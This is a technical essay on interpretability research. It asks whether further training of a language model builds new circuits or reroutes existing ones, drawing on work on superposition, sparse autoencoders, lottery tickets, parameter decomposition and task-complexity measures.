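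A shift this large may not be necessary. Turner and colleagues found that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, even when it clearly helps on average. Changing the mixture of texts could therefore change whether many weights help or hurt on average. New training text could also activate dormant connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights had no effect over millions of tokens because the two features they join were never active together. If new text made both features active at once, the existing connection could start to have an effect.

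Other studies find that the effect of an overlap depends on the data. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) concludes that interference depends jointly on the features' directions and the statistics of when they are active. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), overlap between correlated features can reinforce the correct signal. For example, if French text usually mentions France, a little spillover from the French-text feature to the France feature is more often right than wrong.

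The circuit for "INutions" could be described as either rerouted or new. The connection already had its present strength in the base model, which suggests rerouting. But it was a by-product of compression and served no purpose, so one could also say that the base model had no such circuit until the new text gave it a use. The definition of a new circuit as a computation that no part of the base model carried out favours rerouting, because the base model already added to the score of "utions" every time it read "IN".

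A defender of the distinction can avoid the ambiguity by specifying the data, since whether a connection helps has an answer for the pretraining text and for the new text. A connection can then be reported as harmful on the first and helpful on the second, with no change in its weight. However, the verdict then depends on the data as well as the weights. The defender also cannot assume that such connections are always too weak to be useful. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was the largest direct connection from "IN", but it had a low effectiveness score because "utions" was hardly ever plausible after "IN". Different text could change that. How often further training recruits interference in this way is unknown, since none of these studies followed a harmful weight through further training.

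### Feature lists that depend on the researcher

The argument so far assumes a given list of features. In practice, researchers usually get this list from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is called a feature dictionary, and the researcher chooses its length.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different lengths for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768. Adding unmatched features to the shorter dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so the shorter dictionary had missed information. But the longer dictionaries also contained features that were combinations of simpler ones. When Leask and colleagues trained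 a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features, it split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German.

They illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A short dictionary might have six features, three for colours and three for shapes, while a longer one has nine, one for each combination. Suppose training makes a model write "stop" whenever its input contains a blue square. A researcher could describe the same weights with either dictionary. With the short one, the base model has separate features for "blue" and "square", so training seems to have built a new unit that combines them. With the longer one, "blue square" is already a feature, and training has only connected it to "stop".

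Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were still easy to interpret.

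The disagreement is smaller than these percentages suggest. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent features, and longer training increased the overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and often come from a small group of dimensions that every autoencoder finds but divides into different features. A researcher could ask whether training connected two such groups, without relying on any one feature inside them. This question is coarser, but its answer should depend less on the seed.

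The blue square also has a partial solution. An autoencoder can detect a combination that the model never uses, so an entry in the dictionary doesn't prove that the base model had a circuit for it. The researcher can check whether any later part of the base model responds more to "blue" and "square" together than the sum of its responses to each alone. If no part does, the response to the combination is new, even if the dictionary has an entry for it. The "IN" example doesn't need a dictionary, because both of its ends are tokens.

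### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

The same uncertainty affects whole circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit inside it. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. When they described the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

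Two searches of this network could therefore easily return different circuits. The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Superposition isn't the obvious cause, though, because it happens when a network has too few neurons, and these networks had more than they needed for one logic gate, so several subsets could each compute it. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to fit a huge number of tasks into its weights, which should leave less spare capacity, but it is also vastly larger than these networks, so it is unclear which effect dominates.

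*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in language models, circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent across examples of the same task, but also looked alike across different tasks, largely because they contained the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, but also varied between examples of the same task. A comparison may therefore exaggerate reuse if it uses whole components, or change if it uses neurons.

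Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could be satisfied with any circuit that allows it. To judge whether a circuit is new, a researcher could instead look for facts on which all valid circuits agree. If every circuit that explains the trained model's skill uses the connection from f to g, and the base model's skills never depended on that connection, the verdict is the same whichever circuit the researcher chooses. Listing all circuits is feasible only in tiny networks, but running a search many times with different settings would give a rough substitute.

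### Finding trained networks inside random ones

The most radical premise comes from networks whose weights are never trained. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave an image classifier random weights and never changed them. Instead, training adjusted a score for each weight, and the network used only the highest-scoring 30% of weights in each layer. From a network with 69 million random weights, this procedure selected 20.6 million that classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same accuracy as a network with 21.8 million weights trained in the usual way. Researchers call such a selection a strong lottery ticket.

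Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) that this is to be expected in large enough random networks. For any target network with l layers and weights that are not too large, a random network with 2l layers and enough neurons per layer will, with high probability, contain a selection of weights whose output is within any chosen distance of the target's on every input of limited size.

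The proof builds each weight of the target from pairs of random weights. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.42. A wide random network probably contains a path that multiplies x by about 0.7, applies the ReLU and multiplies by about 0.6. This gives 0.42x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Another path, with weights of about −0.6 and −0.7, gives 0.42x when x is negative. Keeping these two paths and deleting the others leaves a good copy of the target weight. A closer match requires more random paths to choose from.

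Later work extended the result to the architecture of language models. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proved it for attention layers and for transformers without normalization, a rescaling step that most language models use. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) used a single random matrix for all the layers of a translation model, selecting different weights from it for each layer. With pretrained word vectors, the model achieved 98% and 92% of the scores of two trained transformers on two benchmarks.

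The sceptic can now argue that if selecting weights counts as rerouting, the term no longer distinguishes one kind of learning from another. Rerouting means using what is already there. On this broad reading, a random network learns to recognize photographs by rerouting alone, and almost any network could learn almost anything the same way.

But Ramanujan and colleagues' random network produces random outputs when all of its weights are in place, and specifying which 30% of its 69 million weights to keep can take up to about 61 million bits. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, therefore measure the effective size of a pruned network by adding the number of weights kept to the amount of information that the selection contains about the training data. By this measure, a selection learned from data counts as a set of learned parameters, each with the value keep or delete.

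In *LotteryCodec* (2025), Wu, Chen and colleagues describe an image format in which the sender and receiver generate the same random network from a shared seed. To transmit a picture, the sender sends which weights to select, along with some further numbers that guide the network. The receiver needs this information because it could not draw the picture from the random network alone. Selecting weights also doesn't save the sender computation. Malach and colleagues showed that finding the best selection is computationally hard in general, and *Double-Scoring* (2026), which improves on Ramanujan and colleagues' method, needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

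Producing a skill takes far less information in a base model than in a random network. After training had suppressed GPT-2 Medium's toxic output, lengthening seven vectors was enough to bring it back, which is a tiny change compared with choosing among a random network's 69 million weights. If the amount of information needed to produce a skill separates new circuits from rerouted ones, the line between them is again a matter of degree, but it is still meaningful.

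Malach and colleagues also compared deleting single weights with deleting whole neurons, and found that deleting neurons is much weaker. In a network with one hidden layer, deleting neurons achieves no more than training the output weights while leaving the random neurons fixed, which cannot efficiently imitate certain single ReLU neurons. Deleting some of a neuron's input weights changes what it computes, whereas deleting whole neurons leaves the remaining ones unchanged. Rerouting by definition leaves computations unchanged, so deleting neurons counts as rerouting and deleting single weights mostly doesn't. The lottery ticket results therefore don't show that all learning is rerouting. The sceptic can still object that neurons are the wrong units, because under superposition one neuron serves many computations at once, and losing a weight might damage one of them while leaving the others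 intact. To answer this, the defender needs units that each carry out one computation, whether they are smaller than a neuron or spread over many.

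## The view that decomposing the weights restores the line

Some researchers try to find circuits by decomposing the weights. On this view, circuits that share neurons can still be separate, because each makes its own contribution to the weight matrices. If researchers could recover these contributions from a base model, they could check whether a weight update changes the strength of existing ones, connects them differently or adds new ones. The view therefore depends on whether separate circuits can coexist in the same neurons, and on whether any method can find them.

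### Many circuits in the same neurons

An explicit construction shows how circuits can share neurons and stay separate. It combines T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, into one large network with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than T × d, so the circuits must share neurons. At most z circuits are active on any one input.

Each neuron of a small circuit gets several copies among the neurons of the large network, say four. A matrix E_t writes the activations of circuit t to their copies, and a matrix U_t reads them back by averaging the copies. Neurons from two different circuits never have more than one copy in common, so an unrelated neuron can shift the average by at most a quarter of its own signal. If w_t is the small weight matrix of circuit t, the weight matrix between two layers of the large network is

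W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

Each term reads the state of one circuit, applies that circuit's weights, and writes the result to the right copies in the next layer. Adding a term to the sum adds one circuit to the network, and deleting a term removes one.

The circuits still interfere. Active circuits leak some signal into the inactive circuits that share their neurons, and the weights of those inactive circuits return part of it to the active ones in the next layer. Neurons that only inactive circuits use can block this noise by staying at zero until their input is large enough. But a neuron that lets an active circuit's signal through lets noise through as well. For the noise to stay below the signal on every input, the number of circuits can be at most about

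T ≈ D² / (z²d²)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Suppose the large network has 4,096 neurons per layer, each circuit has 16, and four circuits are active at once. With dedicated neurons, the network has room for 4,096 / 16 = 256 circuits. The formula gives 256² / 4² = 4,096. Each circuit then uses 64 of the network's neurons, counting copies, and each neuron serves 64 circuits. Keeping the logarithm lowers the limit to about 630, which is still more than twice the number with dedicated neurons.

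Each new circuit adds noise to the others. The typical noise in an active circuit, relative to its signal, is roughly d√(zT)/D, so four times as many circuits produce twice as much noise. In this example, the ratio is about 0.25 with 1,024 circuits and 0.5 with 4,096. A circuit that training adds can therefore be a separate object and still slightly change how every old circuit behaves, so small changes in an old circuit's behavior don't show that training modified it.

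Superposition reduces the number of neurons needed here, but not the number of weights. The 4,096 circuits have about a million weights of their own per layer in total, while the large network has nearly 17 million. In any arrangement, the circuits cannot have more weights in total than the network that contains them.

The estimate assumes that the circuits work independently, and it may not hold when one circuit uses the output of another. The connection from skill f to skill g would still have a definite place in the sum, as a further term E_g w U_f with its own small matrix w. A greater limitation is that training may not produce anything like this construction, although hand-coded networks can follow it with some adjustments. Even if training does produce it, a researcher who has only W cannot read the terms directly from it, because many different sums give the same matrix.

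### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition tries to choose among these sums by adding requirements that a network's real mechanisms should meet. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates this approach by arguing that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits a network into components that are each as large as the whole network, so it is practical only for tiny networks. It also requires the researcher to guess how many components are active on each input.

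Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper method, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into components of the simplest possible kind:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Component c measures how far the activations point along its read direction v_c and writes that amount along its write direction u_c. A matrix can have more components than it has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate circuits in superposition.

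Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) at the interpretability company Goodfire and applied it to a small language model. VPD trains the components to meet four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Deleting the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
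- Each component is as simple as possible.

A separate network learns to predict which components each input needs.

The strictest part of the third requirement is that the unneeded components can be deleted in any combination. Without this condition, a researcher could invent a component for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, then add a filler component so that they all sum to the model's weights. Each text would need only one component, but the list would be a lookup table that explains nothing about the model. The condition rules out such a list because leaving a few of the other invented components switched on would ruin the output. It also means that if the effects of two components cancel, the method counts both as needed, because deleting just one changes the output even though deleting both does not.

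SPD tests this requirement by deleting random amounts of the components that an input supposedly doesn't need. VPD adds an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most damaging deletions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, an adversary run afterwards could find deletions that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

Circuits that share weights are a harder case. If one component serves two unrelated circuits that are rarely active together, VPD's simplicity penalty favours splitting it into one component per circuit. The split works if the two parts add up to the original component. The terms in the construction above do, but the two doubling circuits that share one weight in Olah and colleagues' toy network do not.

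*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* includes a similar case, in which a small network stores features in superposition and passes them through a matrix that leaves them unchanged. With five features in two dimensions, SPD finds two components in that matrix, both active on every input. A researcher would group them into one mechanism that all five features share. A change to the matrix is then a change to that mechanism and doesn't need to be divided among five circuits. This makes the answer definite, but each feature no longer has a complete circuit of its own.

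### What VPD found in a small language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of those weights. They allowed for 38,912 components, but the trained decomposition used only about 10,000, and the model needed about 205 of these at a typical position in a text. Many have a recognizable role. For example, one component in an attention layer is active on the word "it", and another on verbs such as "is" and "seems" when they follow "it" or "there".

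The number of components in use hardly changed when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for half, twice or four times as many components. When they made a transcoder's feature dictionary eight times longer, 57% of the features in the short dictionary had more than one match in the long one, a sign that features had split. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% after an eightfold increase. These results weaken the sceptic's argument that the parts found depend on how many the researcher asks for.

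The components also span attention heads. One component in a query matrix and another in a key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing their interaction removes this attention in all of those heads. A comparison that counts heads would count this one pair of components as several parts. If training strengthened the pair, several heads could enter a circuit at once without any new mechanism.

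Including the adversary in the search can make a circuit much larger. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.59 to "her". Six components alone raise it to 0.90, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the supposedly unneeded components to leave on, and how strongly. A search that allowed for such an adversary kept 150 components. Ordinary circuit searches don't include one, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many of the circuits these searches find are incomplete. If so, a part that seems to join a circuit during training may already have been contributing in the base model.

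VPD's components do not fully meet the method's own requirements. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the needed components, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02 nats, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after roughly a tenth of its training. They also measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical. An adversarial search for damaging deletions raised it to 0.83 after 20 steps and to 40 after 320.

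Superposition makes perfect robustness the wrong goal, however. Suppose 4,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.01 to the same activation, half of it positive and half negative. The noise mostly cancels. An adversary that deletes only the circuits with negative noise leaves a total of 20, enough to swamp the signal, and all 4,000 circuits would then count as needed although the model is using none of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate the decomposition against an adversary that must use the same deletions on a whole batch of texts, which stops it from exploiting the accidental noise in each one. They have not settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which deletions a researcher would realistically want to make, so the sceptic can fairly object that the method again depends on a cut-off.

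VPD has also not worked well on larger models so far. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three models. They then showed a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 20% of the time for VPD's components in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B, so it could find no common theme in the texts that activate them.

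Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% and 57%. It ties each weight component to one feature in the model's activations, which provides a local training signal. But it omits VPD's training terms for weights and deletions, so its components need not add up to W, and a weight update might change a part of W that no component describes. The researcher must also choose the number of features, which brings back the dependence on dictionary length. Cao and colleagues suggest using the method to compare a base model with a fine-tuned one, but leave this to future work.

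*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed for decomposition by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts. This could be enough for a question about one new skill, since the researcher could choose texts that require the skill.

### Three kinds of weight update

With a good decomposition of the base model, a researcher can describe the weight update in terms of the model's components. Bushnaq and colleagues propose doing this for single training steps. Each step would strengthen or weaken components, modify them, or create new ones outside the span of the old ones, meaning that no sum of multiples of the old ones could produce them. Applying the idea to a whole update gives three basic cases.

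| Change | Update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | ΔW = Σ_c s_c u_c v_cᵀ | Old components become stronger or weaker |
| Joining | ΔW = s u_a v_bᵀ | What component b reads now produces what component a writes |
| New direction | ΔW = s u vᵀ, with u or v outside the old span | The matrix reads or writes something that no component did before |

Rescaling is the clearest form of rerouting, and a component with new read and write directions is the clearest sign of a new circuit. The connection from f to g can be a case of joining. In the earlier worked example, the edit raised one entry of W by 1, which added a component that reads (1, 0), the direction f writes, and writes (0, 1). If one component of the base model already read f's output, perhaps to print it, and another already wrote (0, 1) to supply g, then only the pairing of these two directions is new.

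Bushnaq and colleagues made a change of this kind by hand. They chose a component that is active at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its write direction with the one that makes the model output "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds a trainable low-rank matrix to the existing weights. LoRA trained on 947 examples produced the same behaviour with fewer side effects, while LoRA trained on 10 examples did less damage in nearby text but more in text overall. The task also favoured the hand edit, because they chose emoticons after seeing that the model had several components for them.

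### One number that removes German

A researcher at Goodfire tested pure rescaling on the same model, trying to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. The researcher trained only one number, the strength of a component in the last attention layer. The component's automatically written label mentioned German and no other language. Training on four German tokens was enough to raise the loss on German to about 10.8 nats, the level of random guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens. The loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. LoRA, with at least 55,000 trainable numbers across all 24 matrices, needed 32 German tokens to do as well.

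This comparison makes the method seem to need less data than it does. The decomposition had already used a great deal of German text, and so had the labels the researcher used to find the component. In an earlier version of the experiment, which rescaled 16 components, LoRA caught up with the method and then outperformed it as the amount of German text grew.

The side effects are better evidence that the component is a real unit. The training objective protected English but, by mistake, no other language. Changing the single component barely affected French and Spanish, whereas LoRA damaged both, even when the researcher confined it to the matrix that contains the component. The 16-component version often damaged them too, and most of its components had labels about foreign languages in general. Changing the single component did damage Italian, but a closer look at the texts that activate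 it showed that it responds to Italian as well as German. The damage therefore matched the component's activity, although its label was wrong.

The experiment shows that rescaling can remove an ability. Removing an ability is easier than adding one, because breaking any necessary part is enough. By design, the method cannot make the model do anything that its components do not already do. The more effective solution made the component's strength negative, so that it suppressed the predictions it used to promote. It is unclear whether reversing an old computation still counts as rerouting. VPD's training covers only strengths between 0 and 1, so its requirements don't constrain how a reversed component behaves.

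The same researcher proposed a less restrictive method that would allow components to be joined. Training could change a component, but only along the read and write directions of other components chosen in advance. People would decide which parts of the model may connect, and training would set the strength of each connection. The researcher describes this untested method as a way to learn new circuits, although every direction involved would already exist in the model. The ambiguity about connecting f to g therefore remains even when the components are known.

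### When every update can be written as rewiring

The main difficulty with the three-way scheme follows from elementary algebra, although none of the work described so far derives it. Suppose the base model's components write in only three directions, 120 degrees apart in a plane:

u₁ = (1, 0),  u₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),  u₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Training then adds a component that writes along (0, 1). This direction is 30 degrees from u₂, its closest match, so a researcher might call it new. But

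(0, 1) = (u₂ − u₃) / √3

The researcher could therefore equally describe the update as connecting the component's read direction to two old write directions, with strengths of about 0.58 and −0.58. Since the three directions add up to zero, (0, 1) also equals (u₁ + 2u₂) / √3 and infinitely many other combinations. The weights therefore don't determine whether the new component uses u₃.

The same applies in any number of dimensions. If the old read directions span the whole input space and the old write directions span the whole output space, then every possible update has the form

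ΔW = Σ_a Σ_b s_ab u_a v_bᵀ

Any update is then a collection of joins and never contains a new direction. Superposition makes this situation likely. Cao and colleagues, for instance, used 6,144 components for each matrix of GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions.

Parts of the scheme still work. VPD found only 15 components in one query matrix, which takes its input from a 768-dimensional stream. These components can span at most 15 dimensions, so an update could easily read something that none of them did. Saying that an update only rescales components is also still a strong claim, even when their directions span the whole space. Rescaling allows one adjustable number per component, or about 10,000 for the whole model, while the matrices contain about 28 million weights, so almost no possible update is a pure rescaling.

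Joining old directions is harder to distinguish from adding a new one. Where the old directions span the space, only the number and size of the strengths s_ab can separate the two. The distinction is easier to draw in high dimensions than in the two-dimensional example, where every direction is close to one of the three. If 6,144 directions point at random in 768 dimensions, a further random direction will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with its closest match. Building it exactly from the old directions would usually take 768 of them, whereas a simple join needs a single pair. An update that needs one or two pairs is plausibly rewiring, but one that needs hundreds is hard to describe that way. Between these cases, the answer depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off and how much of the update they are willing to leave unexplained.

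The researcher also needs a rule for choosing among equivalent descriptions. Both ways of writing (0, 1) above use two old directions, so the researcher can't choose between them by counting directions. The sizes of the strengths add up to about 1.15 for u₂ and u₃ and about 1.73 for u₁ and u₂, so choosing the smaller total would select u₂ and u₃. A different rule could give a different list of the parts that training joined.

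The responses of later layers can help classify an update. Suppose these layers read the three old features by taking inner products and applying a ReLU. A signal along (0, 1) gives 0 for the first feature, 0.87 for the second and −0.87 for the third, which the ReLU turns into zero. As long as the later layers stay the same, they will treat the new direction as a somewhat weaker version of the second feature, so in practice the update makes an old connection. If training also changes a later layer so that it responds differently to (0, 1) and u₂, the model has gained a new distinction. The researcher then has to examine several matrices together and cannot classify each update by itself.

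### From components to mechanisms

A different random seed can also change the components. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several times on the same model and matched each component with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for components before training. This measure is strict because it multiplies the similarities of the components' read and write directions, which averaged about 0.5 each. Even so, standard transcoders agreed better across runs, at 0.81 for the most consistent type. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct set of mechanisms, and think there may be a space of equally good sets.

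Separate decompositions of a base model and a trained model would therefore differ even if training had changed nothing. It would be safer to decompose only the base model and describe the update in terms of those components. Repeating this with different seeds would show which conclusions depend on the seed.

A component also belongs to a single matrix, while a mechanism may extend over many, so researchers have to decide which components form one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping that gives the shortest description of what the model uses. The cost of a grouping is

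cost = Σ_i n_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where k is the number of groups, n_i is how often the model needs group i, and r_i is the number of components in it. The first term is the cost of naming a group from the list, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. The researcher chooses α, which sets the balance between them. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully, since the components were usually interpretable without grouping. Their method also considers only components that are active at the same position in a text, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions, as many attention mechanisms do.

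The best rule for grouping may differ from one network to another. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten ways of measuring whether two components belong together. One test used 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms and gave the grouping method the correct number of groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, grouping components by joint need (whether they are needed at the same time) scored 0.99, while grouping them by similar effects on the output scored −0.01. But on 27 artificial decompositions with a known grouping, similar effects scored 0.36 and joint need scored about zero. In the 67-million-weight language model, where the correct grouping is unknown, Mayner sorted the components into 1,024 groups and found that groups based on joint need preserved the model's predictions better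 than the alternatives.

Even with a fixed rule, the choice of α can decide whether training seems to have created a mechanism. For two components that the model needs equally often, Bushnaq and colleagues' cost favours merging them if

α < (p / (1 − p)) × (log₂ k) / 2

where p is the probability that the model needs one of them, given that it needs the other. With 10,000 groups, (log₂ k) / 2 is about 6.6. If p is 20%, the two components merge only when α is below about 1.7, but if p is 80%, they merge whenever it is below about 27.

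Suppose α is 5, and the two components belong to skills f and g. The model needs them together 20% of the time in ordinary text, so they count as separate mechanisms, but 80% of the time in text that requires g of f, so there they count as one. A researcher who grouped the base model's components using ordinary text and the trained model's using text that requires g of f would report a new mechanism even if no weight had changed. Using the same text for both models prevents this mistake, but the researcher still has to decide how much of that text should require g of f.

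## The view that newness is an amount of information

Comparing circuits and decomposing weights both require a list of parts, and whether a circuit counts as new can depend on which list is used. Some researchers avoid the list by asking how much information they would have to add to the base model to get the new behaviour. If a few hundred bits are enough, the base model already contained nearly everything the behaviour needs, whereas if the addition has to be as large as the model itself, the base model contained very little of it. This makes newness a quantity, so borderline cases get intermediate values.

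### Description length

The length of an object's shortest description is one measure of how much information the object contains. One line of code can print a million alternating zeros and ones, so that string contains little information. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. If x is the new edition of an encyclopedia and y is the previous one, K(x) is large, but K(x|y) is little more than the number of bits needed to describe the changes.

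One could apply this directly to the weights and look for the shortest description of the trained model given the base model. But much of a weight update may have nothing to do with the ability in question. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore measure the ability instead of the weights. They define a task T by its possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

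C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program can also use a model's weights θ free of charge, this becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a good model, the program might need only a few lines. The difference in length is the information the model contains about the task.

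These definitions make precise the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. The hypothesis is that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx challenged this by showing that performance keeps rising as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples. The original wording is too vague to tell whether this result refutes it. The new version is that for many tasks C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small. Under this version, raising the score from 70% to 80% may take far more information than reaching 70% did. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off for a "small" program, so they plot program length against performance instead of choosing one.

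### Kilobytes and gigabytes

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build programs that work and measure their length, which gives an upper bound on the complexity. Each program is a Python script that adapts the base model in one of three ways:

- It puts instructions or worked examples in front of every question.
- It stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs.
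- It stores a trained low-rank update and adds it to the model.

The base model itself compresses the stored text. Text that it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A stored update normally takes 16 bits per number. Even a rank-1 update to one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 8,192 numbers, so it takes about 131,000 bits.

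They tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, on school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instructions that software can check, such as "use only lowercase". Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. If this program was a prompt, as most of the shortest programs were, the script accounts for 3,704 of those bits and the stored text for about 650. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

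Getting the best score out of a base model often took much longer programs. Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instructions. SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score, 58.4%, only with about 50 billion bits, enough to replace all three billion of its weights. Even so, pretraining raised Olmo3 7B's best mathematics score from 1.1% to 67.6%, so the strong lottery tickets that exist in large random networks don't make skills easy to extract.

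After the models' developers had trained them further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that later training made existing abilities easier to reach. But successful training always shortens the program needed somewhat, because the weights now contain information that the program previously had to supply. The developers had also used training data for both the mathematics and instruction tasks, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran two further tasks as a check.

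The newness of a trained model's ability has to be measured from its base model. The trained SmolLM3 reached 82.8% in mathematics, and none of the programs built on its base model came close. The only upper bound these results give on the information needed to reach 82.8% is the size of the trained model itself, about 50 billion bits. The gain also can't be attributed entirely to fine-tuning, because SmolLM3 went through an intermediate stage of training on 3.2 trillion tokens.

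### Why the measure needs no features

Vergara-Browne and colleagues planned to compare sparse autoencoder features from before and after training. They gave up after some months because autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint found very different features. Task complexity avoids this problem because it depends only on a program's length and score. Renumbering a model's neurons and rearranging the weights to match doesn't change its output for any prompt. Superposition doesn't make task complexity ambiguous, because the definition doesn't divide the network into parts.

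The length depends on the programming language, but a program in one language can include an interpreter for another, so changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant α. Since α is the same for all tasks, the difference between two tasks can shift by at most 2α. That matters little when one program is a million times longer than another, but α could easily be thousands of bits, which is as long as the shortest programs in these experiments. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also leave standard Python libraries out of the program length, so any task would look trivial if a library contained its solution. *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019), which used Kolmogorov complexity to define a distance between tasks, warns that such quantities may behave well only in an asymptotic regime. Differences of a few hundred bits should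 therefore carry little weight.

The researcher still has to choose a task and a level of performance, but unlike the size of a feature dictionary, these choices are part of the question about the ability.

### What an upper bound can establish

A short program proves that an ability needs little added information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, for example, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Finding only a long program is much weaker evidence that an ability needs a lot of information, because an undiscovered shorter one may exist.

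A trained network can be described in far fewer bits than it takes to store its weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) uses a method in which the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same images. The sender transmits the labels in stages, using the network's predictions to compress them, and after each stage both sides train on the labels sent so far. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, all the labels took 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed size, with a network that classified 99.5% of test images correctly. The saving is similar for fine-tuning. Storing an update to SmolLM3 at one bit per weight takes 3 billion bits, whereas the largest dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used takes about 30 million.

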